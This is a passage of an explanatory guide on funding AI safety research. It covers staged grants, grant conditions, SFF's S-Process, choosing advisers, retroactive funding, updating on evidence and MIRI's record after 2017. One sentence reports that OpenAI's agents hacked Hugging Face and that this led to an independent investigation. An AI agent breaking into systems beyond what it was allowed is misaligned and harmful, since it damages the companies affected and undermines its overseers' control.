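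| Chance of success | Net gain, all at once | Net gain, pilot first | Pilot first is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 80*d* − 38.4 | *d* is above 0.48 |
| 10% | +100 | 160*d* − 40.8 | *d* is above 0.88 |
| 20% | +300 | 320*d* − 45.6 | never |

At 5%, the pilot is worthwhile even if the delay destroys half the value. At 20% it isn't, even if the delay does no harm, because the pilot would wrongly end one in five of the plans that would have succeeded. That loses $80 million of expected value and saves only about $54 million. So urgency is a good reason to give everything at once if the donor is already fairly confident in the organisation. A donor with serious doubts should usually pay for a pilot first, however urgent the problem is.

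Founders who say their work is urgent seldom quantify the urgency, but the donor can estimate it roughly. Suppose the value of the research is proportional to the amount of work done before some deadline, and a six-month pilot runs at a fifth of full scale. The pilot then loses the equivalent of 4.8 months of full-scale work. If the deadline is five years away, the loss is 8% of the total work, so *d* is 0.92 and staging is slightly better even at a 10% chance of success. If the deadline is two years away, *d* is 0.8, and giving everything at once is better at a 10% chance of success, but staging is still better at 5%.

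Few donors can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance, so it helps to compare the two possible mistakes. With *d* at 0.8, staging the grant when the true chance is 10% loses about $13 million compared with giving it all at once. Giving it all at once when the true chance is 5% loses about $26 million compared with staging. On these numbers, a donor who thinks the two chances equally likely should stage.

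The pilot also has to be informative. If its signal is right only 70% of the time, staging is never the better choice at a 10% chance of success. If it is right 90% of the time, staging is better whenever *d* is above about 0.75. A count of papers is a poor signal, and a test of the step most likely to fail is much better. If the founders can't think of such a test that fits into six months, the case for a pilot is weak.

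The donor can also make the delay less harmful. If the second payment is a conditional grant, like part of Resolution's money, recruits can see from the start that the money exists. As a cheaper option, the donor could promise researchers a further year's pay if the pilot fails. For six researchers earning $300,000 each, that would cost at most $1.8 million, far less than committing the other $80 million in advance, and it might persuade people to join who would refuse a six-month contract.

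### How the terms can distort the research

Every condition gives the staff a reason to do whatever satisfies it, even if that makes the research worse.

Hiring targets, a common condition of grants, can push an organisation to lower its standards. Suppose the donor will pay the second half of a grant once the organisation employs ten researchers by the end of the year. If it has eight in November, the founders have a strong reason to accept two people they would have rejected in March. It is safer to release money for each researcher who joins, with no deadline, so that the organisation doesn't lose funding by waiting for the right person.

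Money that can be spent only on computing also influences which experiments researchers run. Researchers with $2 million of computing credit that expires in December will find experiments to spend it on, and may choose methods that need large experiments over ones that mostly need thought. The donor can let the organisation carry over unspent money or use it for salaries. Before each very expensive experiment, someone outside the project can ask which result would change what the team does next.

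Milestones tend to favour predictable work, which takes away much of the freedom that the Howard Hughes scientists had. The donor can instead make payment depend on completing a test, whatever its result. For instance, a team building a lie detector for AI models could receive its next payment once it has compared the detector with simply asking the model whether it lied. An outsider should check the comparison, because the donor may still stop funding the method if it does worse, which gives the team some incentive to present the results in its favour. The donor should also let the team replace a milestone that no longer makes sense, if the team explains the change in writing before the deadline.

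Reports take time from research. If a monthly report takes two researchers two days each, the organisation uses 48 working days a year on reports, about a fifth of one person's time. Monthly reports also encourage researchers to choose projects that show progress every month. Most donors will learn more from a long conversation every six months and a look at the notes the team already keeps. Financial reports can be more frequent because a competent bookkeeper produces the figures anyway.

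Few organisations want to publicise failures when their next grant depends on good news. Resolution has noticed this problem. Its advertisement for a head of operations, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, says the person hired will help decide how to sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". A donor can ask for a short public account of every substantial project the organisation abandons, and can pay for the time it takes to write. Researchers could respond by avoiding risky projects for fear of having to report an embarrassing failure, or could publish details that someone could misuse. The first problem depends on how the donor reacts, because an organisation whose budget is cut after a candid account is unlikely to write another. An outside adviser can deal with the second by approving omissions.

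A donor can also limit its share of an organisation's budget, so that the organisation depends less on a single funder. Stan describes Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, though that amount may be one year's portion of Redwood's two-year funding. Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If one funder changed its mind about Redwood, the public could lose some of this outside scrutiny of AI companies.

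If the donor caps its share of the budget, the organisation has to convince another funder, but its founders have to spend more time raising money and may drift towards topics that several funders like. The second funder may simply have copied the first, which would leave the organisation hardly more independent. A strict cap can also prevent useful spending. If the cap is half the budget and other donors give $2 million, the donor can't give more than $2 million, even if the organisation could use $5 million well. New organisations rarely have several funders at the start, so a cap that tightens over time suits them better, for example from the whole budget in the first year to half in the third.

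An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other money or close in an orderly way. An organisation that spends $250,000 a month would need $1.5 million for six months. Once the staff know that funding will end, the best of them may leave first, and the others may switch to whatever work another funder seems to want. The donor can limit the damage by tying part of the money to finishing experiments and publishing data. It is best to agree on the exit grant at the beginning, partly because a donor who knows that stopping means sudden dismissals may renew a grant out of guilt.

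### Many small grants instead of one large one

A donor could also divide the money among many projects. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads, did this with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the typical grant is between £50,000 and £1 million. The fund began in July 2025 with about £15 million. That was a sizeable addition to the field, because Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year at around $12 million. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

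UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the whole fund was worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution.

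The projects differ so much that one wrong assumption is unlikely to make them all fail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make it easier to predict what a model will be like after training. OpenAI gave $7.5 million. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues that such variety matters because nobody yet knows which approaches will last. It also says that its money doesn't influence the selection of projects, which is an important assurance because the research may criticise OpenAI's own products.

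Small grants mostly suit people who already have an employer. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four projects supported by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, will each receive up to $165,000 a year. That is enough for a professor to employ a student or two, but not for a founder to build an organisation. Coefficient Giving makes very large grants, but also smaller ones of this kind. *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (University of Waterloo, 2025) describes a smaller one, of $412,500 over two years.

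Small grants also take a lot of work to award. If each first-stage application took three working days, the 740 or so unsuccessful ones required about ten years of work. Assessing applications takes time too, and a donor without staff could not do it.

AISI's payment terms suit established institutions better than new ones. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after receiving a report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. The standard agreement for projects funded by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lets recipients claim only for work they have already delivered and paid for. They submit the claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it.

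Suppose a new nonprofit starts work in March and spends £80,000 a month. It claims for March in mid-April and may be paid in mid-May, after spending about £200,000. A university can easily wait that long, but a nonprofit without reserves may be unable to pay its staff. The agreement also cuts the notice period for ending a grant without any breach from three months to 30 working days, about six weeks. The government can protect public money this way, but few researchers would leave a permanent post on those terms.

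Recipients of small grants also depend on funding for the next stage. In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second funding round for that summer. By August, UK AISI was saying on the website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had planned to expand with money from the second round needed another source. A donor who intends a small grant as a first stage should therefore set aside money for the second, or tell the recipient that there may not be one.

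### How quickly to decide

AISI planned to give applicants a decision 14 to 16 weeks after the Alignment Project opened. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, though that sum is several times the likely size of the largest Alignment Project grant.

Coefficient Giving now makes grants faster, partly because it requires only one approval besides the main investigator's. It has also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its usual standard. It wants to move quickly because the work is urgent, but also because it says a shortage of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Shorter investigations let grantmakers start the next one sooner.

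Fewer people now have a chance to catch a mistake. If each approver independently noticed half of all serious errors, one approver would miss half of them and three would miss an eighth. In practice, approvers are less independent because they often read the same summary by the same enthusiastic investigator, so extra approvers catch fewer errors than this calculation suggests. A funder that keeps just one approver should choose someone who is willing to refuse and who did not help to find the grantee.

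Tsimerman's case shows why a funder might hurry. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026. At the end of that month, BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. By 8 September the plan had changed. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced AI models. A funder that needed four months to decide might have found him settled in another job. He might also have started the institute anyway.

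A funder could not learn everything important in 12 days. The medal is exceptional evidence of mathematical ability, and Tsimerman had already shown an interest in the subject by co-writing a paper on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. Neither fact shows that he can run an institute, or that mathematicians new to AI safety will produce anything useful in one semester. His co-founder, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, had at least worked on safety-related funding, having helped develop the procedure that Lightcone Commons uses.

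The speed is easier to defend because the $10 million was only an initial grant. Jackson says in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute is still looking for other funders and will begin its first research semester in January. If all 30 places are filled and the whole grant goes on that semester, each place will cost about $330,000. By the summer, a donor considering a second grant could ask how many participants are still working on AI safety, and whether specialists at AI companies think the problems the participants chose are worth solving.

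A donor can often work in the same way, by approving a first instalment within two weeks and making the slower checks during the months it funds. The donor should schedule those checks when making the first payment, and tell the founders that quick approval of the first instalment does not mean the second will be approved.

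## When the donor cannot judge the research

Coefficient Giving can approve money in 12 days because its staff can do the slower checks afterwards. Someone with $5,000 to give has no staff, and a single specialist's review could cost more than the gift. An engineer who has just sold $5 million of shares could pay for reviews but may have no time to read them. Both can let someone else decide, but then they have to judge that person instead of the research.

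A fund pools donors' money and lets its managers choose the grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, runs one that raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690. Donors to a fund are trusting whoever manages it at the time. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for a lot of AI safety work, decided to step down in 2026, they closed the fund because they believed donors had trusted them in particular. Its successor has a new team, so the old fund's record is little help in judging it. To check a fund, a donor can read its reasons for a few grants made two or three years ago, find out what the money produced, and see whether the managers have ever called a grant a mistake.

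A single adviser who publishes recommendations under their own name is easier to check, because the donor can compare old recommendations with what happened next.

A regrantor is someone who can award grants from a budget without asking permission for each one. The funder trusts the regrantor's contacts as much as their judgement, because a well-connected person hears about projects before they have a website. On the funding platform Lightcone Commons, a regrantor can pay a project $10,000 immediately. If the next regular round also favours the project, the $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Regrantors can therefore keep giving if other evaluators agree with their choices a few months later, long before most research could show results. They can win that agreement by backing people the evaluators already admire.

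A donor lottery lets donors rely on their own judgement, but only if they win. Suppose 100 people each put in $5,000, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $500,000 goes. Each has a 1% chance of directing $500,000, so on average each still directs $5,000. The winner can reasonably spend a month on the decision and $10,000 on specialists, which is 2% of the pot but twice the original gift. The other 99 don't have to research the decision, but they need to trust the organiser to run a fair draw and to send the money where the winner wants, within the law. A lottery works less well for people who would not know which specialists to hire.

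### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. SFF estimates for 2026 ran from $20 million to $40 million. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn wanted to be able to tell people truthfully that he did not control the decisions. Otherwise he would have had to wonder whether everyone he talked to was after a grant.

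Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". It now works roughly like this:

1. An applicant asks for a quick "speculation grant" from one of about 40 regrantors, who each have around $250,000. Only applicants who get one are guaranteed consideration in the main round.
2. Each recommender, as SFF calls its evaluators, draws a curve of what additional money would be worth, as on Lightcone Commons, for each organisation they want to assess.
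3. Software takes the recommenders in turn and sends a slice of money to whichever organisation that recommender now values most, allowing for what it has already received.
4. The recommenders look at the result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and change their curves until the last meeting ends.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to decide how much money should follow each one's advice, and can adjust the final grants.

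This invented example shows how the turns work with two recommenders, Ann and Ben. The numbers are the value each recommender puts on the next $100,000.

| | Organisation X | Organisation Y | Organisation Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, falling by 2 each time | 5, falling by 1 each time | 0 |
| Ben | 4, falling by 1 each time | 0 | 9, falling by 3 each time |

If Ann and Ben each direct $300,000, Ann gives all of hers to X, because even the third slice is worth 6 to her. Ben gives his first two slices to Z. On his own he would give the third to X, but Ann has already put $300,000 there, so another slice is worth only 1 to him and he gives it to Z instead. X and Z get $300,000 each. If the funder trusts Ann more and lets her direct $400,000 of the $600,000, she gives her last slice to Y, and Ben gives his $200,000 to Z.

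Z gets half the money in the first case even though Ann thinks it is worthless. SFF intends this because it would rather fund organisations that excite at least one recommender than ones that everybody finds acceptable, though recommenders can publicly disown a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund instead averaged its managers' scores, which ranged from −5 to +5, and at one point required an average of 2.9. An applicant with scores of 5, 0 and 0 would have averaged 1.7 and got nothing.

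SFF's rule suits unusual new organisations, which tend to divide opinion, but it also helps weak ones that happen to charm one recommender. This risk grows with the number of recommenders. The funder's main protection is to give less money to recommenders with poor judgement, which requires knowing who they are. Other donors may not know, because three of the twelve recommenders in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) chose to stay anonymous.

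### What a recommender can check in 30 hours

SFF told its recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work in 2026. They had some 200 applications, or about nine minutes for each. Shapira (2026), one of the recommenders, expected each recommender to direct $3–4 million, which is at least $100,000 for each of the 30 hours.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has been a recommender four times. In 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant. He wrote that relying heavily on rules of thumb was "inevitable", and told readers to assume that no organisation on his list had received as much attention as it deserved, unless he already knew the organisation from elsewhere. After the 2026 round, he reported that nobody could keep so many applications in their head and that the process "was clearly breaking down".

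Another recommender in that round was harsher. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) describes faulty software and recommenders who often relied on AI summaries, and its author thinks he read no application in full. One experienced colleague had drawn curves implying that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them when the author objected. The organisers replied that recommenders divided up the applications and had to form opinions on only 50. That still leaves 36 minutes for each. The organisers also pointed out that the regrantors had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so urgent projects did not have to wait for the main round.

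Even this critic guessed that SFF's grants do more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same money. An SFF grant shows other donors that at least one well-informed person was keen on the organisation. That person may have spent half an hour on the application or known the founders for years. The grant doesn't show that anyone rang the referees, so a donor who wants to rely on it should find out who recommended it and ask what they checked.

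Mowshowitz's published list leaves out organisations he considers a poor use of extra money, without saying so, as well as others he had no time to examine. A donor can therefore learn almost nothing about a new laboratory from its absence, and would do better to ask him directly. He puts his own policy nonprofit, Balsa Research, at the top, and his next choice is Habryka's organisation, to which he discloses close ties.

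Mowshowitz (2026) said in December that he had not had time to renew the list, and offered a shorter update instead. Anyone still using the 2025 edition is relying on judgements that are at least a year old. He already had somewhat less confidence in organisations he had last looked at in 2024.

In the update, Balsa, which campaigns against a law that keeps foreign ships out of domestic American trade, also admits that it gave about $60,000 to two teams of academic researchers and that neither had produced meaningful results so far. Balsa's Jennifer Chen wrote that they had overvalued peer-reviewed publications and underestimated how hard it was to find suitable scholars, since economists at prestigious universities have plenty of other options. A donor checking an adviser should look for admissions like this one, which includes the sum, the result and what the organisation now does differently.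 It is, however, a small sample of Mowshowitz's judgement and has nothing to do with AI.

### Choosing an adviser without being an expert

A donor who can't tell good alignment research from bad may not be able to tell a good adviser from a bad one either. In an online discussion about funding this research, one participant suggested that donors support only work that they, or people they trust, can check. The participant said everyone else could leave the decision to a friend with more technical knowledge or give to another cause. A sceptic asked how a layperson could find such a friend except by judging appearances, which is how they would otherwise have judged the charity.

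The reply conceded that choosing an adviser is not much easier than choosing whom to fund, and that mistakes are unavoidable. It suggested talking to several people and noticing whose ideas hold up, who seems curious, and whose view of the world leads to correct predictions. A donor can also work with someone on a small project. No single test is enough, because people learn to imitate whatever signs of good thinking donors look for. Large grantmakers aren't necessarily better placed to judge, since applicants have the strongest reasons to deceive the people with the most money.

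A donor can still use some of these tests without knowing about alignment. The donor can ask an adviser to assess something in the donor's own profession, and see whether the adviser notices the difficulties and admits what they don't know. The donor can also ask for written predictions about several organisations, such as whether each will still employ its founding researchers in a year, and check them later. An adviser who bluffs about the donor's profession will probably bluff about alignment too, though one who passes both tests can still be wrong about it.

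The discussion also showed why a prediction needs to be definite. One participant had put the chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, at "less than 15%" within 50 years. After talking with her, another participant wrote that their comments had greatly understated how sceptical they both were. The second participant's own figure was between 0.5% and 1%, and the first participant's was reportedly similar. A donor who knew only the earlier statement would have thought her far less sceptical than that, and would have had little basis for calling her prediction wrong if the technology arrived early.

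The sceptic also admitted to a less rational worry. He did not want to feel duped if he helped to fund somebody who then produced little, and it was easier to give to a grantmaking charity and let it take responsibility for the choice. Plenty of donors probably delegate for this reason. Delegating makes them feel better, but it improves the grant only if the grantmaker knows more than they do.

### The complaint about scoring sheets

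The head of the Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied for AI legislation, asked the main AI safety funders for money and learned little from their refusals. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas, doubted its political skills and said it did not meet an "especially high bar", but gave no scores. After the group ran out of money in 2025, its head argued that these funders decide by intuition because they have no written scoring rubric, a list of how many points each quality is worth. He thought this let them favour researchers, whom they knew and resembled. By his count, their grantmaking teams had four academically minded people for every political advocate.

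He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services. In those competitions, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the homes it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He would let grantmakers override the total score if they explained why in writing.

He sent five funders a draft of his criticism, and some of their staff corrected details. Individual grantmakers also responded to his main point. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria, and that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another said that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guess. An unnamed grantmaker worried that applicants would game the scores, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings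 with congressional staff if meetings raised their score.

The claim about other funds is wrong, since he could name foundations that publish such sheets. The worry about gaming is more serious, especially for research. Anyone can count homes after a year, but a new laboratory has no results to count yet, and awarding points for expected papers would encourage safe, publishable work. Scores also don't remove personal judgement, as the poor agreement among NIH reviewers shows. He had an obvious interest in the matter and did not show that friendship had changed any particular decision. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria, including track record and cost-effectiveness, though it said it weighed them as a whole.

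A scoring sheet could, however, cover the checks instead of the results. It could record whether anyone had spoken to someone who had worked under the founder, and whether the founders had named a finding that would make them stop. Donors who delegate would benefit most, because they could see which checks the funder had made without making the checks themselves. Longview says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends, and a prospective donor can ask to see the predictions from two years ago.

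### When a small gift only replaces a foundation's money

Even a well-chosen gift may not increase the budget of the organisation that receives it. Suppose a foundation has decided that a laboratory should have $2 million this year and will cover whatever others don't. If a small donor gives $10,000, the foundation gives $1,990,000. The laboratory still has $2 million, and the foundation keeps $10,000 that it would otherwise have given.

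That isn't necessarily a waste, because the foundation may spend the money it saves on its next-best grant. But Coefficient Giving says staff time limits it more than money does, so $10,000 it saves may go unspent for years. *SFF is very suboptimal* notes that Good Ventures, whose money Coefficient Giving directs, is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund.

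A gift does more when the foundation can't or won't fill the gap. Some organisations are too politically awkward for a large institution to fund. Habryka (2025), in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, claimed that institutional funders had cut back their support for his organisation because of politics rather than doubts about its work. He was appealing for donations, so a donor should ask the funders for their version. Other organisations need independence from the foundation, for instance because they assess companies in which its backers own shares. A donor who wants to provide that independence should check who else is funding the organisation. Lightcone Commons is open to many funders, but Dustin Moskovitz, who is behind Good Ventures, expected to supply about $5 million of its first round.

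A small gift can bring in additional money when a foundation caps its share of the budget. If the foundation will pay up to half and is waiting for others to pay the rest, an extra $10,000 from a small donor brings in another $10,000. The donor can ask the founders which funders they have approached, what each one said, and whether any would reduce its grant if the donor gave. If the founders don't know, they can ask the foundation.

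Donors can take this reasoning too far. Mowshowitz objects to people who give only when a project would otherwise collapse, because they reward organisations for putting their best work at risk and penalise those that keep a reserve. He also warns that the obviously good opportunities probably have funding already, so what remains includes many that other funders rejected for good reasons. He advises donors to give where they know something the foundations don't. A former colleague of an unknown researcher may be in that position, even with only a few thousand dollars to give.

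### Paying after the results

With retroactive funding, the donor pays for research after it is done. This is the only method here that avoids judging an organisation before it has results. The donor or an adviser still has to judge the results, but that is easier than predicting whether a plan will work.

A one-in-ten chance of payment in three years doesn't pay researchers' first salaries, and a computing company won't accept it for its services. Somebody has to provide the money earlier, and that person makes the judgement the donor has avoided. Otherwise, only founders with savings can take part.

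An impact market tries to attract such people by selling them shares in a project. If the project succeeds, a donor may later buy those shares. Astral Codex Ten planned to offer shares in projects that its own grants programme had turned down, according to a passage reproduced in the reference page *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. It had lined up five potential buyers, including SFF and three other funds. For legal reasons, investors could use any profits only for charitable giving.

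If a donor pays only for successful research, the payment must also cover the projects that fail. If a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, its backers break even only if the donor pays $10 million when it succeeds. The donor would spend the same amount, on average, to get one success by funding such projects directly. The donor saves money only if the backers choose projects better. If one in five of their projects succeeds, the price can fall to $5 million, but it rises back to $10 million if they think there is only a 50% chance that the donor will keep the promise. Backers also have too little reason to avoid dangerous projects, because they share in the reward for helpful research but don't pay for the damage from harmful research.

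Mowshowitz suggests a looser version, in which donors reward people for past work and trust them more with their next project. He considers Daniel Kokotajlo a very strong case. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he gave up what looked like most of his wealth to keep his right to speak about the company. He later led the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might develop. A reward like this could pay the first salaries at a new organisation. But a donor who gives it for that purpose is still funding the new work before it has results, and has to ask whether the earlier achievement required the skills the new work needs.

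## What should change the donor's mind after the grant

Once a donor has paid, the organisation's staff choose most of what the donor hears about it. They report new papers, new colleagues and invitations to speak. Unless the donor has decided beforehand what would count as bad news, they will seldom find any in these reports.

### Writing the test before paying

The donor can fit the test on one page. For each observation, the page needs a date and the action the donor will take. If the founders plan to build a lie detector for AI models, the donor might write:

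| By | Observation | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | The detector does better than simply asking the model, on models that other people trained | Continue | Stop paying for this method and ask what the team would try instead |
| Month 12 | The two researchers whose records justified the grant still work there | Continue | Speak to whoever left before paying more |
| Month 24 | A group with no ties to the founders uses the detector in its own research | Consider a larger grant | Don't renew |

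The donor should define "no ties" at the same time, for instance as never having worked for the organisation, taken its money or studied under a founder. Two years later, the donor will be tempted to count a founder's former student as having no ties. The donor should also name the person who will check each line, preferably someone who did not recommend the grant, and leave a copy with a friend who will notice if the wording changes.

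Founders who see the page in advance can object to an unfair test, but they can also work towards passing it. Working towards it does little harm if they can pass only by doing good research, so the donor should choose observations that are hard to fake.

Theoretical work may need a long deadline, because a donor who gave it only six months would mostly be testing how well the staff explain themselves. One donor who supported MIRI after the critical review of 2016 wrote that its staff had repeatedly failed to explain an idea to him, then succeeded more than a year later. He had thought the theory of how an ideal agent makes decisions was almost irrelevant to AI safety, and came to see how it might matter.

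### How far one observation should move the estimate

Suppose the donor starts with a 10% chance that an organisation's approach is sound. If it is sound, there is a 30% chance that no outside researcher will use any of its results within two years, because good work can take time to spread. If it is unsound, the chance is 90%. After two years without any outside use, the probability that the approach is sound is:

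(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.84, or about 3.6%

Now suppose that unaffiliated researchers build on the results within two years in 50% of cases if the approach is sound, and in 5% if it isn't. If they do, the probability becomes:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53%

The good news has more effect than silence because it is ten times as likely when the approach is sound as when it is unsound, whereas silence is only three times as likely when the approach is unsound. Even after the good news, the approach has almost an even chance of being unsound, since researchers also build on ideas that turn out to be wrong.

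These figures leave room for an intermediate outcome, in which outsiders try the results but don't build on them. This has a 20% chance if the approach is sound and a 5% chance if it isn't, so it would raise the probability that the approach is sound from 10% to about 31%. Before the grant, silence has an 84% chance, the intermediate outcome 6.5% and the best outcome 9.5%. Weighted by these chances, the three later estimates average exactly 10%. They must average to the starting estimate, so a donor who finds that every possible outcome would increase their confidence has made a mistake.

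The hypothetical $100 million plan in the discussion of staged funding broke even at a 5% chance of success. If a sound approach always succeeded, a donor who saw a 3.6% chance that the approach was sound should refuse to fund such a plan, while a donor who put that chance at 53% should be keen to fund it.

Founders whose work nobody has used will reply that two years is too short, and they may be right. If sound work of this kind goes unused for two years 60% of the time instead of 30%, a lack of users after two years lowers the estimate only to 6.9%, and the plan is still worth funding. Before making the grant, the donor should therefore ask specialists how long similar results took to find users, and ask the founders to write down their own guess. The founders will then find it harder to argue later that a much longer wait is normal.

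If an organisation keeps all its results secret, outsiders can't use them, whether or not its approach is sound. Both probabilities of silence in the calculation are then 100%, so the donor's estimate stays at 10% however long the donor waits.

### Which evidence is strongest

An observation is strong evidence if it is much more likely when the research is good than when it isn't. The table lists observations roughly from strongest to weakest.

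| Evidence | Effect on the donor's estimate | What the organisation can fake or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers use the results | Large rise | Little, unless it pays or trains the users |
| A result surprises the critics | Large rise | It can choose weak critics |
| An honest negative result | Fall for the approach, rise for the people | It can publicise a harmless failure and hide a serious one |
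| Staff leave | Fall, depending on who leaves and why | The reasons, more easily than the departures |
| The mission changes | The old estimate no longer applies | It can present a retreat as a discovery |
| Many papers | Very small rise | Almost all of it |
| Praise from the funder | Almost none | It can supply the facts and comment on the draft |

Researchers often cite a paper only to show that they know it exists, so a citation doesn't show that they used it. The donor can ask the people who cited the paper what they would have done differently without it. If they would have done the same thing, the citation should change the donor's mind about as much as another paper from the organisation would.

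When making the grant, the donor can pay two sceptical specialists for an hour each to write down which result they think the team won't achieve. Without that record, it would be hard to tell whether a later success had surprised them, because many critics will remember having expected it. If the team achieves the result, and the sceptics agree that it has, that is better evidence than praise from supporters.

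Departures are hard to interpret because AI companies may offer researchers several times their salary. The donor learns little when one person leaves for such an offer. But if three senior researchers leave within a few months and all doubt the plan, the donor should take their doubts very seriously, because they have seen the unpublished work. The donor should also ask whether people who left had to promise not to criticise the organisation.

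Papers are weak evidence of a sound approach because a team can divide one result into four papers or choose problems that journals like. Suppose a new organisation with a sound approach has a 60% chance of publishing ten papers in two years, and one with an unsound approach has a 50% chance. Ten papers would then raise a donor's estimate of the chance that the approach is sound from 10% to about 12%. A funder's praise is even weaker evidence, because its staff chose the organisation and look wise if it succeeds. A renewed grant is better evidence than praise because the funder is spending more money, but often the same people make that decision.

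### MIRI after 2017

Donors can try this ranking on MIRI, Redwood Research and a 2015 grant competition. These cases appear here because they are well known. Organisations that closed quietly after a year are much harder to find, so nobody can use these three to calculate how often grants made before results succeed. They only show how different kinds of evidence work in practice.

In 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant, MIRI began new lines of research that needed engineers as well as mathematicians. It wanted to find a way of building AI that people could understand and direct more easily than today's neural networks. A year later, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 update* that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them.

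He gave several reasons. An insight into controlling AI might also help someone build a more powerful system, and it was hard to tell in advance which insights would. Researchers reported that they thought more freely in meetings that would stay private. MIRI's half-formed ideas took a long time to write up, and few outsiders seemed to benefit from them. Soares compared these ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

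Soares acknowledged that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting, and he expected MIRI to bear the full consequences. His reasons are plausible, but an organisation with no results could give the same ones. He also wrote that many at MIRI had views about which short-term achievements would indicate progress. A donor could have asked MIRI to give a list of those achievements to a specialist whom both sides trusted, and to let that person check MIRI's progress against it every year without revealing the research.

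MIRI made yearly forecasts of its research progress. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), staff rated their progress in each research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compared the ratings with their earlier predictions. For 2017, they had predicted a 1 for research on building AI systems that people could trust to act for them, but later gave themselves a 4. They warned that new categories made their 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been. But the same staff made the predictions and assigned the ratings, and an outsider could not have said what separated a 3 from a 4. The ratings also left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, which was its largest effort in these years.

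One of MIRI's targets, which was easy to check, was to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019. It later reported that it had added two so far. But a donor would have learned from this only how well MIRI was recruiting, because an organisation can meet a hiring target even if its research idea is bad.

In 2018, Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon". By the end of 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff were leaving, while others still hoped to rescue the research.

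This statement is much stronger evidence than two years of silence, because it came from the people who knew the work best and had most wanted it to succeed. If leaders gave up on 5% of sound approaches and 50% of unsound ones, their announcement would lower a donor's estimate of the probability that the approach is sound from 10% to about 1%.

The same statement is a reason to trust MIRI's leaders more, because they publicly abandoned their own favourite project. MIRI also put off a formal fundraiser that winter until it had firmer plans to show donors. But it could afford to wait, because Open Philanthropy had already given it $4.38 million that year. A donor who had taken the funder's continued support as a sign that the research was going well would therefore have been wrong.

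MIRI continued smaller lines of research in public. Scott Garrabrant had published a new mathematical way of describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy had worked on how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be wrong. A donor could have asked unaffiliated researchers whether they used either. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the rest, so a favourable answer would not have shown that the private work was good.

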